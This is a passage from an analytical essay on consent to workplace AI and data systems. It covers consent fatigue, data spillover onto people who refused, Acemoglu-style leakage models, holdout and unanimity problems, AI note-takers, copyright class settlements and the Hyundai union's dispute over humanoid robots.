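Suppose the employer runs 12 AI tools and makes four material changes to each of them a year, such as a new vendor or a new purpose for the data. If it asks all 100 workers about every change, they will together make 4,800 decisions a year. At five minutes each, that is 400 hours. A body representing the workers would make 48 decisions. If it had five members, they could spend an hour and forty minutes discussing each change and use the same 400 hours in total.

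The totals make individual consent look worse than it is, though. Each worker would get about one request a week and spend four hours a year answering. If workers answered during paid hours, the employer would lose about 0.2 percent of a full-time workforce's time. Attention in Anthropic's experiment fell over dozens of requests in one session, which doesn't show that it would fall at one request a week. The employer can also stop asking about tools that it can't switch off for one person. If only four of the 12 tools can be switched off that way, each worker has 16 decisions to make a year instead of 48.

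A better argument for the representative body is that five minutes is too short for a worker to find out how a vendor's new model decides who is slow. If understanding each change takes an hour, the 100 workers would need a total of 4,800 hours a year, while five representatives would need 240. The representatives can also hire an expert and question the vendor.

But representatives can get tired too, and the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. A workforce that votes on every change instead of electing representatives again faces 4,800 decisions, and turnout may well be low.

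### Asking less often without asking someone else

Several proposals would reduce the number of requests while leaving the choice to each person. One is Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every website a person visits not to sell or share her data. It came out of California's privacy law, under which companies may generally use people's data until those people opt out. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, object that technology companies can decline to offer the signal, as the makers of Chrome and Safari have done. They add that it doesn't let people choose which data to share with which sites, and that users still have to understand what they are choosing. California has partly addressed the first objection with a law, signed in October 2025, that is due to require browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

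The lack of detail matters less for a refusal than for a permission. If a worker says "never use my data for discipline", her employer can respect that even if she doesn't know about every future tool. But if she says "use my data for anything", she hasn't agreed to any definite purpose, so her consent fails the specificity condition. A standing signal can therefore spare people from having to refuse each new request, but it can't provide much valid consent to new uses.

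The European Commission proposed a signal of this kind in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One of the package's aims was to "limit consent fatigue", according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have obliged websites to respect choices that people set once in their browsers. Heer (2026), in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*, quotes Google's view that Article 88b relied on a "proven-failed architecture". An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed, but Kyi and colleagues attribute this to weak adoption by browsers and a lack of enforcement. A legal duty to obey the signal would have helped with enforcement.

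The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 and struck out the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council would instead let websites set cookies without consent for six purposes, including measuring their audience, and make a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament must still settle its own position and then negotiate with the Council. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. The privacy group noyb criticized the Council in June for dropping the signal, saying that Europeans would have to make "billions of clicks per year" as a result. In September noyb published an *Open Letter* in which 19 organizations, businesses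 and academics urged the EU to "kill the cookie banner".

The Council's waiting period preserves individual choice, but it applies to each site separately, so someone who refuses 500 sites and keeps returning to them could still get 1,500 requests a year. The exemptions reduce the number of requests by ending the need for consent, so legislators would decide on everyone's behalf for those six purposes. That may be sensible for counting visitors, though Rudl points out that it would also make some tracking easier.

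Another idea is to let software answer for people. In predictive consent, a program learns a person's privacy preferences and predicts what she would choose. Kyi and colleagues object that the predictions may be inaccurate, that people won't know what the program has learned about them, and that it needs a lot of personal data to work. The need for data is a problem for workers who want less monitoring, because the program would have to monitor them first. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025) suggests a more modest role for personal AI assistants, which would watch how companies use a person's data and alert her to new uses.

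If the software predicted workers' choices correctly 95 percent of the time, it would still make 240 mistakes a year over 4,800 decisions, and some of them would put unwilling workers into a system. Tired people may well make more mistakes than that. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But those commands were dangerous for anyone, which is easier to check than whether a particular worker would mind having her pace recorded.

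A prediction also isn't consent, however accurate it is. If consent requires an act, as Apeiron and colleagues argue, a worker who would have said yes still hasn't consented. She can fix this by authorizing the software to answer for her, as people authorize a lawyer, but its answers count only within the limits she set and understood. It also matters who supplies the software, because an employer that installed both the pace recorder and the program that agrees to pace recording would in effect be giving itself permission.

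People can also exercise control after a system has started. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupt the agent more often. A worker's scanner could similarly have a switch that lets her stop the recording at any time. That would give her the easy withdrawal O'Neill recommends, and she wouldn't have to think about it until she wanted to use it. But the switch would protect only people who notice that something is wrong, and it couldn't undo what the employer had already done with the data.

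### Consent that permits less

The legal scholar Daniel Solove would change what consent permits instead of how often people give it. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that most privacy consent is a fiction, under both European opt-in rules and American opt-out rules, and that better notices won't fix it. He would keep consent, because people would have even less say without it. But he proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between valid consent and none, and let it grant only a weak and limited license to use data. Companies that rely on it would have to obtain it properly, be loyal to the people who gave it, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks. A court or regulator could still find the consent invalid at any time.

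Suppose a worker at the end of a long shift taps yes to a request about "performance data". On Solove's approach, the employer could perhaps use data on her speed to plan staffing, as she might expect. It probably couldn't use the data to discipline her or let the vendor train a model on it. A careless yes would harm her less, and companies would gain less by wearing people down or steering them, so the proposal is useful against manipulation as well as fatigue.

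One drawback of a rule against defeating workers' expectations is that a worker who has read everything and wants to share her data can't permit much more than a tired colleague can. The law could make an exception where the employer shows that she understood the request, though that would require a more thorough procedure and more of her time. A more serious difficulty is that expectations change. If every warehouse times its workers, they will come to expect it, and the rule will protect them less. Courts and legislators would then have to decide which uses are acceptable whatever workers expect, so much of the protection would come from legal limits rather than consent.

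### From "people can't decide" to "someone else may decide"

The evidence on fatigue shows that people can't give careful thought to every system that affects them. It doesn't follow that a representative body should decide for them. If a patient is too exhausted to read the consent form for an optional operation, the surgeon waits until she has rested. Her exhaustion doesn't entitle her neighbors to sign the form for her. The warehouse employer can also wait, or run three tools instead of 12.

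The inference is even weaker because the employer helps cause the fatigue by choosing how many tools to run and how often to change them. If overwhelming workers with requests justified bypassing them, an employer could get around the seven objectors by asking everyone too often.

Defenders of collective decisions can reply that waiting can harm workers. If one of the 48 changes would prevent back injuries, leaving it out hurts those who would have welcomed it. This is a good reason for somebody to decide quickly, but it doesn't settle who should decide, and the employer could give the same reason for deciding alone.

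Delegation can fill the gap for some workers. Someone who joins a union and knowingly leaves such questions to it makes one decision instead of 48 and authorizes the union to make the rest. But the seven objectors may not have joined, and fatigue doesn't give the union authority over them. Kyi and colleagues, who would have randomly chosen panels consent on behalf of users, also give reasons that would apply even if everyone had unlimited time to read. They argue that people's data are connected, so one person's consent can expose others, and that some of the resulting harms fall on whole communities.

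## How one person's consent affects people who never agreed

If 93 warehouse workers let their employer record their pace and seven refuse, the employer can still learn a good deal about the seven. This is an example of data spillover, which happens when one person's data reveals something about someone who shared none, or lets a system affect them. Data spillover counts against the second step of the argument for opt-in, that a system affects only the people who consented to it.

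### How a pattern reaches people who refused

Spillover usually begins when some members of a group share their data. Software finds a pattern that links what they disclosed to facts that are easy to observe about anyone, and the operator applies the pattern to people who disclosed nothing. Suppose the 93 pace records show that workers who have recently changed shifts slow down in the last two hours of the day. The employer has the shifts of all 100 workers in its personnel files, so it can estimate the pace of the other seven without timing their scans.

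Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how the American retailer Target inferred which customers were pregnant. A few customers had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts found what was distinctive about these women's purchases and looked for similar purchases in other customers' records, so Target could identify women who were probably pregnant but hadn't told it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's disclosures expose everyone who resembles them. They add that refusing to disclose protects people less the closer the volunteers come to being a representative sample.

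The employer can sometimes use subtraction to learn about workers who don't share their data. If its shipping records show that the 100 workers handle an average of 100 parcels an hour, and the 93 who share their data average 101, the other seven must average about 87. The employer can't tell which of them is slow, but it has a reason to watch all seven. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) makes the related point that if almost everybody consents to online tracking, refusing may itself make someone conspicuous.

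People can also hand over other people's data directly. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, recounts that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data from about 270,000 people who had downloaded an app, and through them got the Facebook profiles of about 87 million users. A rule against passing on friends' data would prevent that, but it wouldn't have stopped Target, whose registry customers disclosed only facts about themselves.

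Informing the people who share their data does little to protect those who never agreed. In a user study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) showed participants what language models had inferred about them from their phones, which changed what they said they would share. But those inferences concerned the participants themselves. A worker may understand exactly what her pace record reveals about her and validly agree to share it, and the record will still help her employer judge a colleague.

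It is easy to exaggerate what AI can infer. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions the belief that it can extract any sensitive fact from almost any data. Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*, cite an estimate that a person's social ties alone provide about 95 percent of the attainable accuracy in predicting her, but the attainable accuracy may be low. Although inaccurate predictions protect people's secrets, the system can still affect them, for example if the employer disciplines one of the seven because of a bad estimate of her pace.

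### What a refusal is worth when others share

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from its users. Each user has a "type", a number the platform would like to know, such as how fast a worker usually works. Her data show her type plus random noise. Types are correlated, so one user's data is also evidence about another's. The platform offers each user a price, and she accepts or refuses. Her loss depends on how much the platform learns about her from all the data it buys, including other people's. The paper measures this "leaked information" as the reduction in the mean squared error of the platform's best estimate of her type.

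Take two workers, Maya and Ruth, and let the employer be the platform. Their types each have a variance of 1, the noise in their data has a variance of 1, and the correlation between their types is 0.8. With no data, the employer's expected squared error about Ruth is 1. If only Ruth shares, it falls by 0.5, because half the variation in her data is noise. If only Maya shares, it falls by 0.8²/2 = 0.32, although Ruth has disclosed nothing. If Ruth then shares as well, it falls further by

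(1 − 0.32)² / (2 − 0.32) ≈ 0.275.

| | Leaked about Ruth if she refuses | Leaked about Ruth if she shares | What refusing protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya refuses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maya shares | 0.32 | 0.595 | 0.275 |

Maya's decision therefore nearly halves what Ruth can protect by refusing. It also lowers the price of Ruth's data, because the least she will accept is the amount that refusing protects multiplied by the value she puts on privacy. If that value is 1, her price is 0.5 when Maya refuses and 0.275 when Maya shares. Maya is in the same position, so the employer can buy both records for 0.275 each. At a correlation of 0.9, it would pay about 0.44 for both, less than the 0.5 it would pay for one alone.

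In this model, the price of people's data is low even when they value privacy highly, and they aren't making a mistake by accepting it. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, protecting a person's data is worth little once other people's data has revealed most of what it contains. People's willingness to give up data for little or nothing therefore doesn't by itself show that they hardly value privacy, although some economists have taken it as evidence of that.

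Voluntary sales can leave every seller worse off. Suppose Maya and Ruth each value their privacy at 2, while the employer values the same information at 1. The employer offers each of them 0.55. If each expects the other to accept, it makes sense for her to accept too. Each then gives up privacy worth 1.19 to her and receives 0.55. Together the two workers lose 1.28, and the employer gains only 0.09.

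The same formulas show that an employer needs few volunteers to make inferences about the workers who refuse. If the correlation between any two of the 100 workers is only 0.3, data from 93 workers explain about 28 percent of the variance in a refuser's pace, and data from 20 workers explain about 23 percent. The seven refusers would therefore be hardly better protected if 73 of the volunteers changed their minds.

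Acemoglu and colleagues find that the market does the most damage when people who care a lot about privacy resemble people who don't. One of their examples has two communities of ten people. Members of the first value privacy at 0.9, slightly less than the platform values their information, so they always sell. If members of the second value it at 5, a correlation of only 0.08 across the two communities makes the market do more harm than good. Competition between platforms doesn't solve this and may make it worse.

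Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy called decorrelation, in which a trusted mediator collects everyone's data and removes whatever the sellers' data reveal about people who refuse. For Maya and Ruth, the mediator could subtract 0.8 times Ruth's figure from Maya's and pass on the result, which is uncorrelated with Ruth's type. That would make step 2 true for this kind of spillover, but the mediator needs Ruth's figure to do the subtraction. If Ruth objects to anyone timing her, decorrelation requires what she refused. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the mediator is fully reliable, and they don't address how to ensure that.

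### Privacy as a public good

A public good, such as clean air, is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, argue that privacy has some of the same features. If most of a workforce keeps records of how fast they work private, the employer can't build a good model, and this protects even a worker who sells her own record. Each worker may then be tempted to sell her record and rely on the others to keep theirs private.

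Fairfield and Engel are fairly optimistic that communities can manage public goods without heavy-handed government intervention. In experiments on public goods, people cooperate much more than standard economic theory predicts, and communication, the framing of the choice and penalties for not cooperating all help. The example of Maya and Ruth partly supports this view, because talking to each other might be enough to get both to refuse. If they first agree to refuse, neither is still tempted by an offer of 0.55, because a worker who sold alone would lose privacy worth 1.

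Cooperation probably wouldn't be enough for 100 workers who value privacy differently, since some would sell their data no matter what the others did. Their colleagues could penalize them, perhaps by shunning them, but that would put pressure on a choice that opt-in is supposed to leave free. Barocas and Nissenbaum would instead stop treating consent as the only safeguard. They point to medicine, where experts review a risky study before anyone asks a patient to sign a consent form.

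Lovato and colleagues try to fix consent by making each person's permission depend on other people's. In their model of a social network, a user can choose to share her posts only with contacts whose own settings block third-party apps. They simulated this on Facebook friendship networks from American colleges in 2005, with two-thirds of users keeping the weakest setting. Under the usual settings, a third party that controlled 1 percent of those accounts and could see people up to two links away could observe at least 90 percent of all users.

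In the simulation, the number of exposed users fell sharply once about one in five made their sharing conditional. When a third did so, close to half of all accounts avoided exposure, including some whose owners had never changed their settings. Lovato and colleagues call this side benefit "herd privacy". But when users were on two platforms, few gained much unless nearly all of those with conditional sharing coordinated their settings across both.

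These are simulations with assumed preferences, and Lovato and colleagues concede that users would still need to understand what they were agreeing to. Conditional consent also works best when data travels between people who know each other. Target compared strangers' purchases, so a pregnant customer couldn't have protected herself by choosing her friends carefully.

### Data as a relation between people

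Acemoglu and colleagues treat spillover as a harm that a sale of data does to outsiders. Viljoen, a legal scholar, thinks spillover is central to the data business. She argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble each other, so that they can apply what they learn to anyone with the same features. She calls a person's relation to the company collecting their data "vertical" and their relation to others who share their features "horizontal". Privacy law mostly regulates the vertical relation.

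In her main example, Adam, a former gang member, posts pictures of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and trains tattoo-recognition software on its pictures. The police then use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared his pictures willingly and approves of how the police used them, so giving Adam stronger rights over his data would not help Ben.

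Viljoen thinks the wrong in cases like this is unequal social relations, which paying people a fair price for their data wouldn't fix. She proposes democratic control over the purposes and conditions of data collection. She compares a company, Watercorp, with a public authority, Waterorg, both of which collect detailed records of households' water use. Watercorp might sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg aims to share out water fairly during droughts, and if many households refuse to provide their data, its plans will be worse for everyone, especially in the poorest and driest districts. Viljoen thinks Waterorg could even be justified in making collection compulsory, if its institutions represent all the interests at stake.

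The comparison is a good argument that purpose and control matter as well as consent. But Waterorg's purpose is unusually benign, which makes compulsion easier to accept. A public authority could also collect water records to find households with more occupants than their leases allow, and a majority might vote for it. Viljoen partly allows for this by mentioning constitutional limits and special concern for minorities. The more the scheme's legitimacy depends on those limits, however, the less it depends on the vote.

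### General facts and harmful uses

Spillover shows that step 2 is false as it stands, but defenders of opt-in can weaken it to say that the system doesn't wrong anyone who hasn't consented. Many effects on other people aren't wrongs. A baker who opens a shop takes customers from the baker next door without wronging him. Suppose the volunteers' data show that twisting while lifting causes back injuries, and any supervisor can see that one of the seven twists when she lifts. The employer now knows that she is at risk, but learning this doesn't seem to wrong her. If it did, medical research would wrong every patient who resembles the volunteers.

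This objection is also a problem for collective authorization. If learning a general fact about a group wrongs none of its members, the employer needs neither the members' permission nor a union's to learn it.

If the employer wrongs the worker, it probably does so when it uses what it has learned. It could move her to lighter duties, or find an excuse to dismiss her before she gets hurt. The law can forbid the dismissal directly, whoever supplied the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that rules have to act on inference, because consent to collection can't prevent harm to people whose data nobody collected. Its suggestions include banning particular inferences, removing the data that make them possible, and using differential privacy, which limits what results can reveal about any one person. Differential privacy seems the least useful of these against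 spillover. It can hide whether Maya's record was in the data, but the employer can still learn a pattern from the whole workforce and apply it to Ruth.

Defenders of individual consent can also change when the operator asks for consent. They may say that if the employer applies the model to the seven, it is using the system on people who refused and has therefore broken the opt-in rule. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) gives this position some support from economics. In its model, one firm passes data about a customer to a second firm, which uses it to set prices for similar customers. Those customers may gain or lose. Suppose an insurer charges a high price to anyone it thinks has more than a one-in-three chance of wanting generous coverage. If other people's data raise its estimate for one customer from 30 to 36 percent, she faces the high price, and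 if they lower it from 36 to 30 percent, she gets the discount.

Sun finds that the best rule in this model lets each customer veto the use of other people's data in setting her own price. Customers who would lose can then refuse and those who would gain can allow it, so the rule does better than a ban or no regulation. Since some customers gain from spillover, there is good reason not to treat all of it as harm. The result also shows that individual consent can sometimes deal with spillover if the operator asks the person it is about to judge, as well as the person whose data it collects.

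Such a veto would be harder to use in the warehouse. A worker would have to know that the employer is estimating her pace from her colleagues' data, and objecting may suggest that she expects a bad result. A veto over estimates about her also wouldn't change a target based on everyone's average speed, which the employer can't set separately for each worker. Where workers have reason to fear objecting, a rule against the harmful use would protect them better.

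Some collective agreements also look badly aimed when compared with rules on use. A union that negotiates only over which scans the employer may record doesn't address what happens to the seven. But a union can also bargain over uses, for example by getting the employer to promise never to discipline anyone based on an estimated pace. Legislators can't foresee every use in every warehouse, so such agreements may be a useful addition to the law.

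### Groups that exist only in a model

A union can deal with spillover inside the warehouse because it can represent both the workers who share data and the workers the employer uses that data to judge. Many groups affected by AI have no such body. Suppose a vendor trains software on records from forty warehouses, sorts the workers into clusters, and rates one cluster as likely to slow down after the sixth hour. The members of that cluster don't know each other or know that the cluster exists, and the next update may move them to a different one. They can't elect a representative, and a representative couldn't find them to report back.

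The customers Target thought were pregnant were in much the same position, as are people who have the same tattoo as Ben. Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, asks Fairfield and Engel to clarify what they mean by a group and what sort of government intervention protecting privacy might require. Their optimism about communication depends on the first answer, because people who don't know they are in a group can't agree on anything.

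This difficulty counts more against collective authorization than against individual consent. An operator could ask each person for consent before applying a model to her, even if she has never met anyone else in her cluster, but it can't bargain with the cluster as a group. Randomly chosen panels of users might include some of the cluster's members, but only by chance.

An existing body's decisions may also affect people it doesn't represent. Suppose the warehouse union lets the vendor train a model on its members' records in return for higher pay, and the vendor sells the model to another company. Workers there will be affected by a deal they had no vote on, much as Ben is affected by Adam's decision. Giving a say to everyone the model might be used on would require industry-wide negotiations or legislation.

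Voting doesn't reduce the spillover, even when everyone affected can vote. If the workers vote 93 to 7 to share pace records and the employer exempts the seven from recording, the employer learns as much about the seven as if the 93 had consented individually. A majority that cares little about privacy may vote to sell its data as readily as its members would sell theirs individually. But a collective decision gives the seven a chance to persuade the others or to get conditions attached, such as a ban on estimating the pace of anyone who hasn't shared her data.

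## Holdouts: when one refusal can stop everyone

The warehouse employer can exempt the seven objectors from pace recording but not from the shift schedule, which isn't separable. If the employer needs each worker's consent to the schedule, all 100 have to agree, so individual consent becomes a unanimity rule. A holdout is a person or group whose refusal, under such a rule, blocks what the others accept.

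Unanimity is hard to reach even among people who mostly agree. Suppose each of the 100 workers has a 99 percent chance of accepting the schedule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. If each worker's chance is 95 percent, the chance that all accept is about 0.6 percent. For an even chance of unanimity, each worker has to be about 99.3 percent likely to accept.

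Real workers talk to each other, so their answers aren't independent. If a respected colleague's support made each of them 99.9 percent likely to agree, the chance of unanimity would rise to about 90 percent. But workers must also be able to withdraw their consent. Suppose all 100 agree, and each then has a 1 percent chance of changing her mind in any month. The chance that the schedule lasts a year is then about six in a million.

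### The cost of requiring more votes

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If the rule requires few votes, other people can impose decisions that harm someone who voted no. The harm a member can expect from such decisions shrinks as the required number rises, and it disappears under unanimity, since anyone can veto what would hurt her. But getting more people to agree takes more time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock think a sensible person would choose the rule that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort spent bargaining.

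Let k be the number of votes required out of 100, and suppose that the expected harm is a(100 − k) and the bargaining cost is 0.01k². The number a measures the stakes. The total cost is

a(100 − k) + 0.01k²

and it is lowest when one more required vote adds as much to the bargaining cost as it takes off the harm. This happens at k = 50a, or at 100 if 50a is larger than that.

| Stakes (a) | Best k | Harm | Bargaining cost | Total |
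|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 37.5 | 56.25 | 93.75 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for requiring unanimity. The workers might let about half of the group decide how the scanner displays shifts, but each might want a veto over software that can get them fired.

This result assumes that bargaining gets no harder when more is at stake, which is doubtful. A worker whose signature is worth a lot to the employer can ask a lot for it, especially if the other 99 have already signed. If the bargaining cost is instead proportional to the stakes, at 0.01ak², the best k stays at 50 however large a is.

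The formula also leaves out the harm of doing nothing, an objection that the political scientist Douglas Rae raised against Buchanan and Tullock. A veto can block a schedule that would have prevented back injuries. If each additional required vote adds 1 to the expected loss from blocking good systems, the best k at a = 2 falls from 100 to 50. So the model helps show what a choice of rule depends on, but it can't show that unanimity is right for high stakes in general.

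Buchanan and Tullock reconcile majority decisions with individual consent by having people unanimously agree in advance to a rule that requires less than unanimity. Workers who don't yet know which systems will hurt them might all accept a two-thirds rule, and someone who later loses a vote has at least consented to the rule. But most workers already know a good deal about how these systems would affect them. A worker of 60 with a bad knee can guess how she will do under a pace system, and she has no reason to accept a rule that will let faster colleagues impose one.

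### Why paying people to agree stops working

Compensating a holdout tends to fail in large groups, even when the employer gains more from the schedule than the workers lose, which should leave enough money to make everybody better off. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed why in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990).

Suppose the schedule would save the employer $700 per worker a year. It would cost each worker between $0 and $1,000 in inconvenience, with every amount equally likely, and only she knows her own figure. The average loss is $500, so with 100 workers the total savings almost certainly exceed the total losses. But a worker who would lose $100 has a strong incentive to claim $900. Because she is one of 100, her claim hardly affects whether the schedule is affordable, but it greatly affects how much compensation she gets.

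The employer can design a scheme in which workers do best by reporting their losses honestly, but it is expensive. In this example, the employer has to budget twice each worker's true loss, once to cover the loss and once to make up for what she could have gained by exaggerating. That averages $1,000 a worker, and the employer has only $700.

| Workers | Schedule is worth having | All accept a flat $700 | Best possible scheme goes ahead |
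|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 3% | About 13% |
| 100 | Almost always | Practically never | Less than one time in a million |

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem is more general than this example. Under fairly broad conditions, the chance that a group carries out a worthwhile project falls toward zero as the group grows, whatever scheme it uses. The conditions that matter most here are that anyone may refuse, the project must pay for itself, and people's losses are independent and private. An employer that could observe each worker's real loss would avoid the problem, but some of the workers object to that kind of observation.

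Dropping the right to refuse also solves the holdout problem. If the workers vote on a flat payment of $700, about 70 of them gain and the proposal passes easily. The workers as a group gain a net $20,000, while about 30 of them lose an average of $150 each. This is the best economic argument for collective authorization of inseparable uses. But it is an argument from benefit, and Simmons would point out that a large surplus doesn't give the 70 a right to impose losses on the 30. Still, anyone who insists on everyone's consent has to accept that a large group will miss out on many arrangements that nearly all its members want.

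A veto can cause waste even when nobody exaggerates. The legal scholar Michael Heller began *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) with post-Soviet Moscow, where many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement. Several agencies and owners each held some right over a shop, and any of them could keep a tenant out. In a commons, such as an open pasture, too many people can use a resource, so they wear it out. Heller called the reverse case an anticommons, where too many people can exclude others and nobody uses the resource. A company that wants permission to train an AI model on several hundred thousand books faces something similar. Some of the owners are dead or impossible to find, so the company can't get their permission even though they never refused.

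### Strategic and conscientious refusal

A strategic holdout refuses in order to get more than she would lose under the arrangement, while a conscientious holdout thinks the arrangement is wrong and would refuse no matter what she was offered. Most people find the conscientious holdout easier to respect, so a procedure that could tell the two apart would be useful.

Offering money doesn't reliably separate strategic holdouts from sincere objectors, since both may accept it. A worker who takes $900 to accept the new schedule may be caring for a sick parent at night and really lose $900 by the change, so her acceptance doesn't show that she exaggerated. Other workers will also learn from the offer that they can get money by refusing, so the next system will have more than seven objectors.

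Another possibility is to ask people for their reasons. Countries with a military draft have long experience with this because they had to distinguish pacifists from men who just preferred not to serve. West Germany questioned conscripts about their consciences at oral hearings, which favored those who spoke well. From 1984 it dropped the hearing for most of them and made civilian service a third longer than military service. A man who chose 20 months of hospital work over 15 in the army gave some evidence that his objection was sincere. Under this method nobody has to judge sincerity, but it penalizes sincere objectors too. It also works only because an army can do without one conscript, whereas nobody can opt out of a schedule that covers everyone by accepting a longer alternative.

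The most workable approach is probably to remove the reward for pretending to object. If the employer offers all 100 workers the same terms and never improves them for someone who refuses, those who still refuse most likely have a real objection. But the employer then can't compensate the worker with the sick parent for her larger loss.

Even a perfect test of sincerity wouldn't settle what to do. A worker who believes that no machine should decide when people see their children deserves to be taken seriously, and if the AI could schedule the others without her, she should be exempt. But if her refusal stops a schedule that the other 99 want, she is deciding their hours as well as her own. Strategic refusal isn't always disreputable, either. The employer bargains for the best terms it can get, and it isn't obvious why a worker may not do the same when the employer needs her consent.

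### AI note-takers and the consent of every speaker

Some laws already require unanimous consent to a common use of AI, the note-taker that joins a video call, records it and writes a summary. US federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents, but California and several other states require the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. A class action filed in California in August 2025 accuses Otter.ai of recording people who had never agreed to its note-taker and using their conversations to train its models.

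If eight colleagues are on a call and each is 95 percent likely to agree to an AI transcript, all eight will agree about two-thirds of the time. When one refuses, somebody takes notes by hand instead. The veto is tolerable because the group is small and the notes are nearly as good as a transcript. It does more harm if one of the eight is deaf and relies on the transcript, because protecting one person's privacy then makes it harder for another to take part.

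An AI note-taker could leave a refuser's words out of the transcript, but it would have to process her speech to recognize her voice, and the others' replies would reveal much of what she said. So it can only partly exclude her while it records everyone else.

If each of 100 people in an online meeting has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to be recorded, the chance that all of them agree is again 0.6 percent. Organizers avoid this problem by announcing the recording and treating everyone who stays as having consented. That may satisfy the law, but an employee who has to attend is in much the same position as Hume's passenger. A strict unanimity rule gives organizers a strong reason to lower the standard for consent, and that reason gets stronger as meetings get larger.

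### Treating silence as a yes

Copyright law deals more openly with owners who don't respond. A class settlement or a collective license can cover every owner in a group except those who opt out. Owners who can't be found no longer block the agreement, and an author who refuses withdraws only her own books.

Google tried this for its book-scanning project after authors and publishers sued it. The proposed settlement would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the owners objected. About 6,800 class members opted out, and in March 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal. He held that it went well beyond the dispute over scanning because it gave Google rights to sell whole books in the future. He also held that owners shouldn't have to come forward to stop a company that had copied their work without asking. He suggested that an opt-in settlement would answer many of the objections,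 but opt-in would have left out the books whose owners nobody could find, which were a large part of the project's value. Chin later ruled that Google could lawfully scan the books and display short extracts without permission.

The $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* is narrower. Authors sued the AI company for downloading their books from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a deal that pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It binds authors in the class who didn't opt out, so an author who never heard of the case may lose a claim. But it releases only claims about past conduct and doesn't license any future use of her book. That seems much easier to defend than the Google settlement, because someone has to decide how to compensate for past copying, whereas a company can still ask permission before it copies anything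 else.

Spain considered going further than either. In November 2024 its culture ministry published a draft decree on extended collective licenses for training general-purpose AI models. Under such a license, an organization that represents many rightsholders can also license the works of non-members who have not opted out. Nordic countries have used similar licenses for decades, for example in broadcasting. Many authors and artists protested, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

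These schemes deal well with strategic holdouts. An author who demands $1 million has no leverage if the company can train on the other 480,000 books without hers, although a few large publishers acting together might. The schemes also protect an author who objects on grounds of conscience, provided she hears about the license before training begins, since her book's influence can't easily be removed from a trained model. They work less well for an author who never hears about the license. Her silence isn't consent, so the license rests on collective authorization with a right to opt out, and it needs a good reason why the organization or the court may speak for her.

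Opting out works for books because a company can remove one from the training data and keep the rest. It doesn't work for the 100 workers, because they share one schedule. For uses like that, the remaining alternative to giving each person a veto is to make a decision that binds the whole group.

### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robots

A union that can agree on behalf of all its members removes their individual vetoes, but it can also become a holdout itself, as Hyundai Motor found in 2026. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use the robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and at other factories later. In January the union at its South Korean plants warned that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement", as The Korea Times (2026) reported. The union expected a "huge employment shock". A robot like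 Atlas would cost up to 14 million won (about $9,500) a year to maintain, while Hyundai's workers earn an average of 40.45 million won in base pay, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026).

Critics presented the warning as obstruction. Korea JoongAng Daily's *이미 짐 나르는 테슬라 옵티머스, 현대차 공장 문턱도 못 넘은 아틀라스* (2026) argued that Hyundai was falling behind Tesla, which has no company-wide union and was already trying out its own humanoid robots in Texas. The article added that European carmakers with strong unions had met little resistance, but its main example, a BMW plant where a robot worked for 11 months, is in South Carolina. It also quoted the union as refusing to let a single Atlas onto the factory floor, but the quotation omits the words "without an agreement". The omission matters because a union that wants no robots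 at all is a conscientious holdout, while one that wants no robots without an agreement is asking for a say and probably has terms in mind.

Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the Hyundai Motor union's terms were guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI, and that more than 86 percent of its roughly 40,000 members voted in June to authorize a strike. The company answered that existing laws gave enough protection and that it was too early to predict what AI would do to jobs, according to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*.

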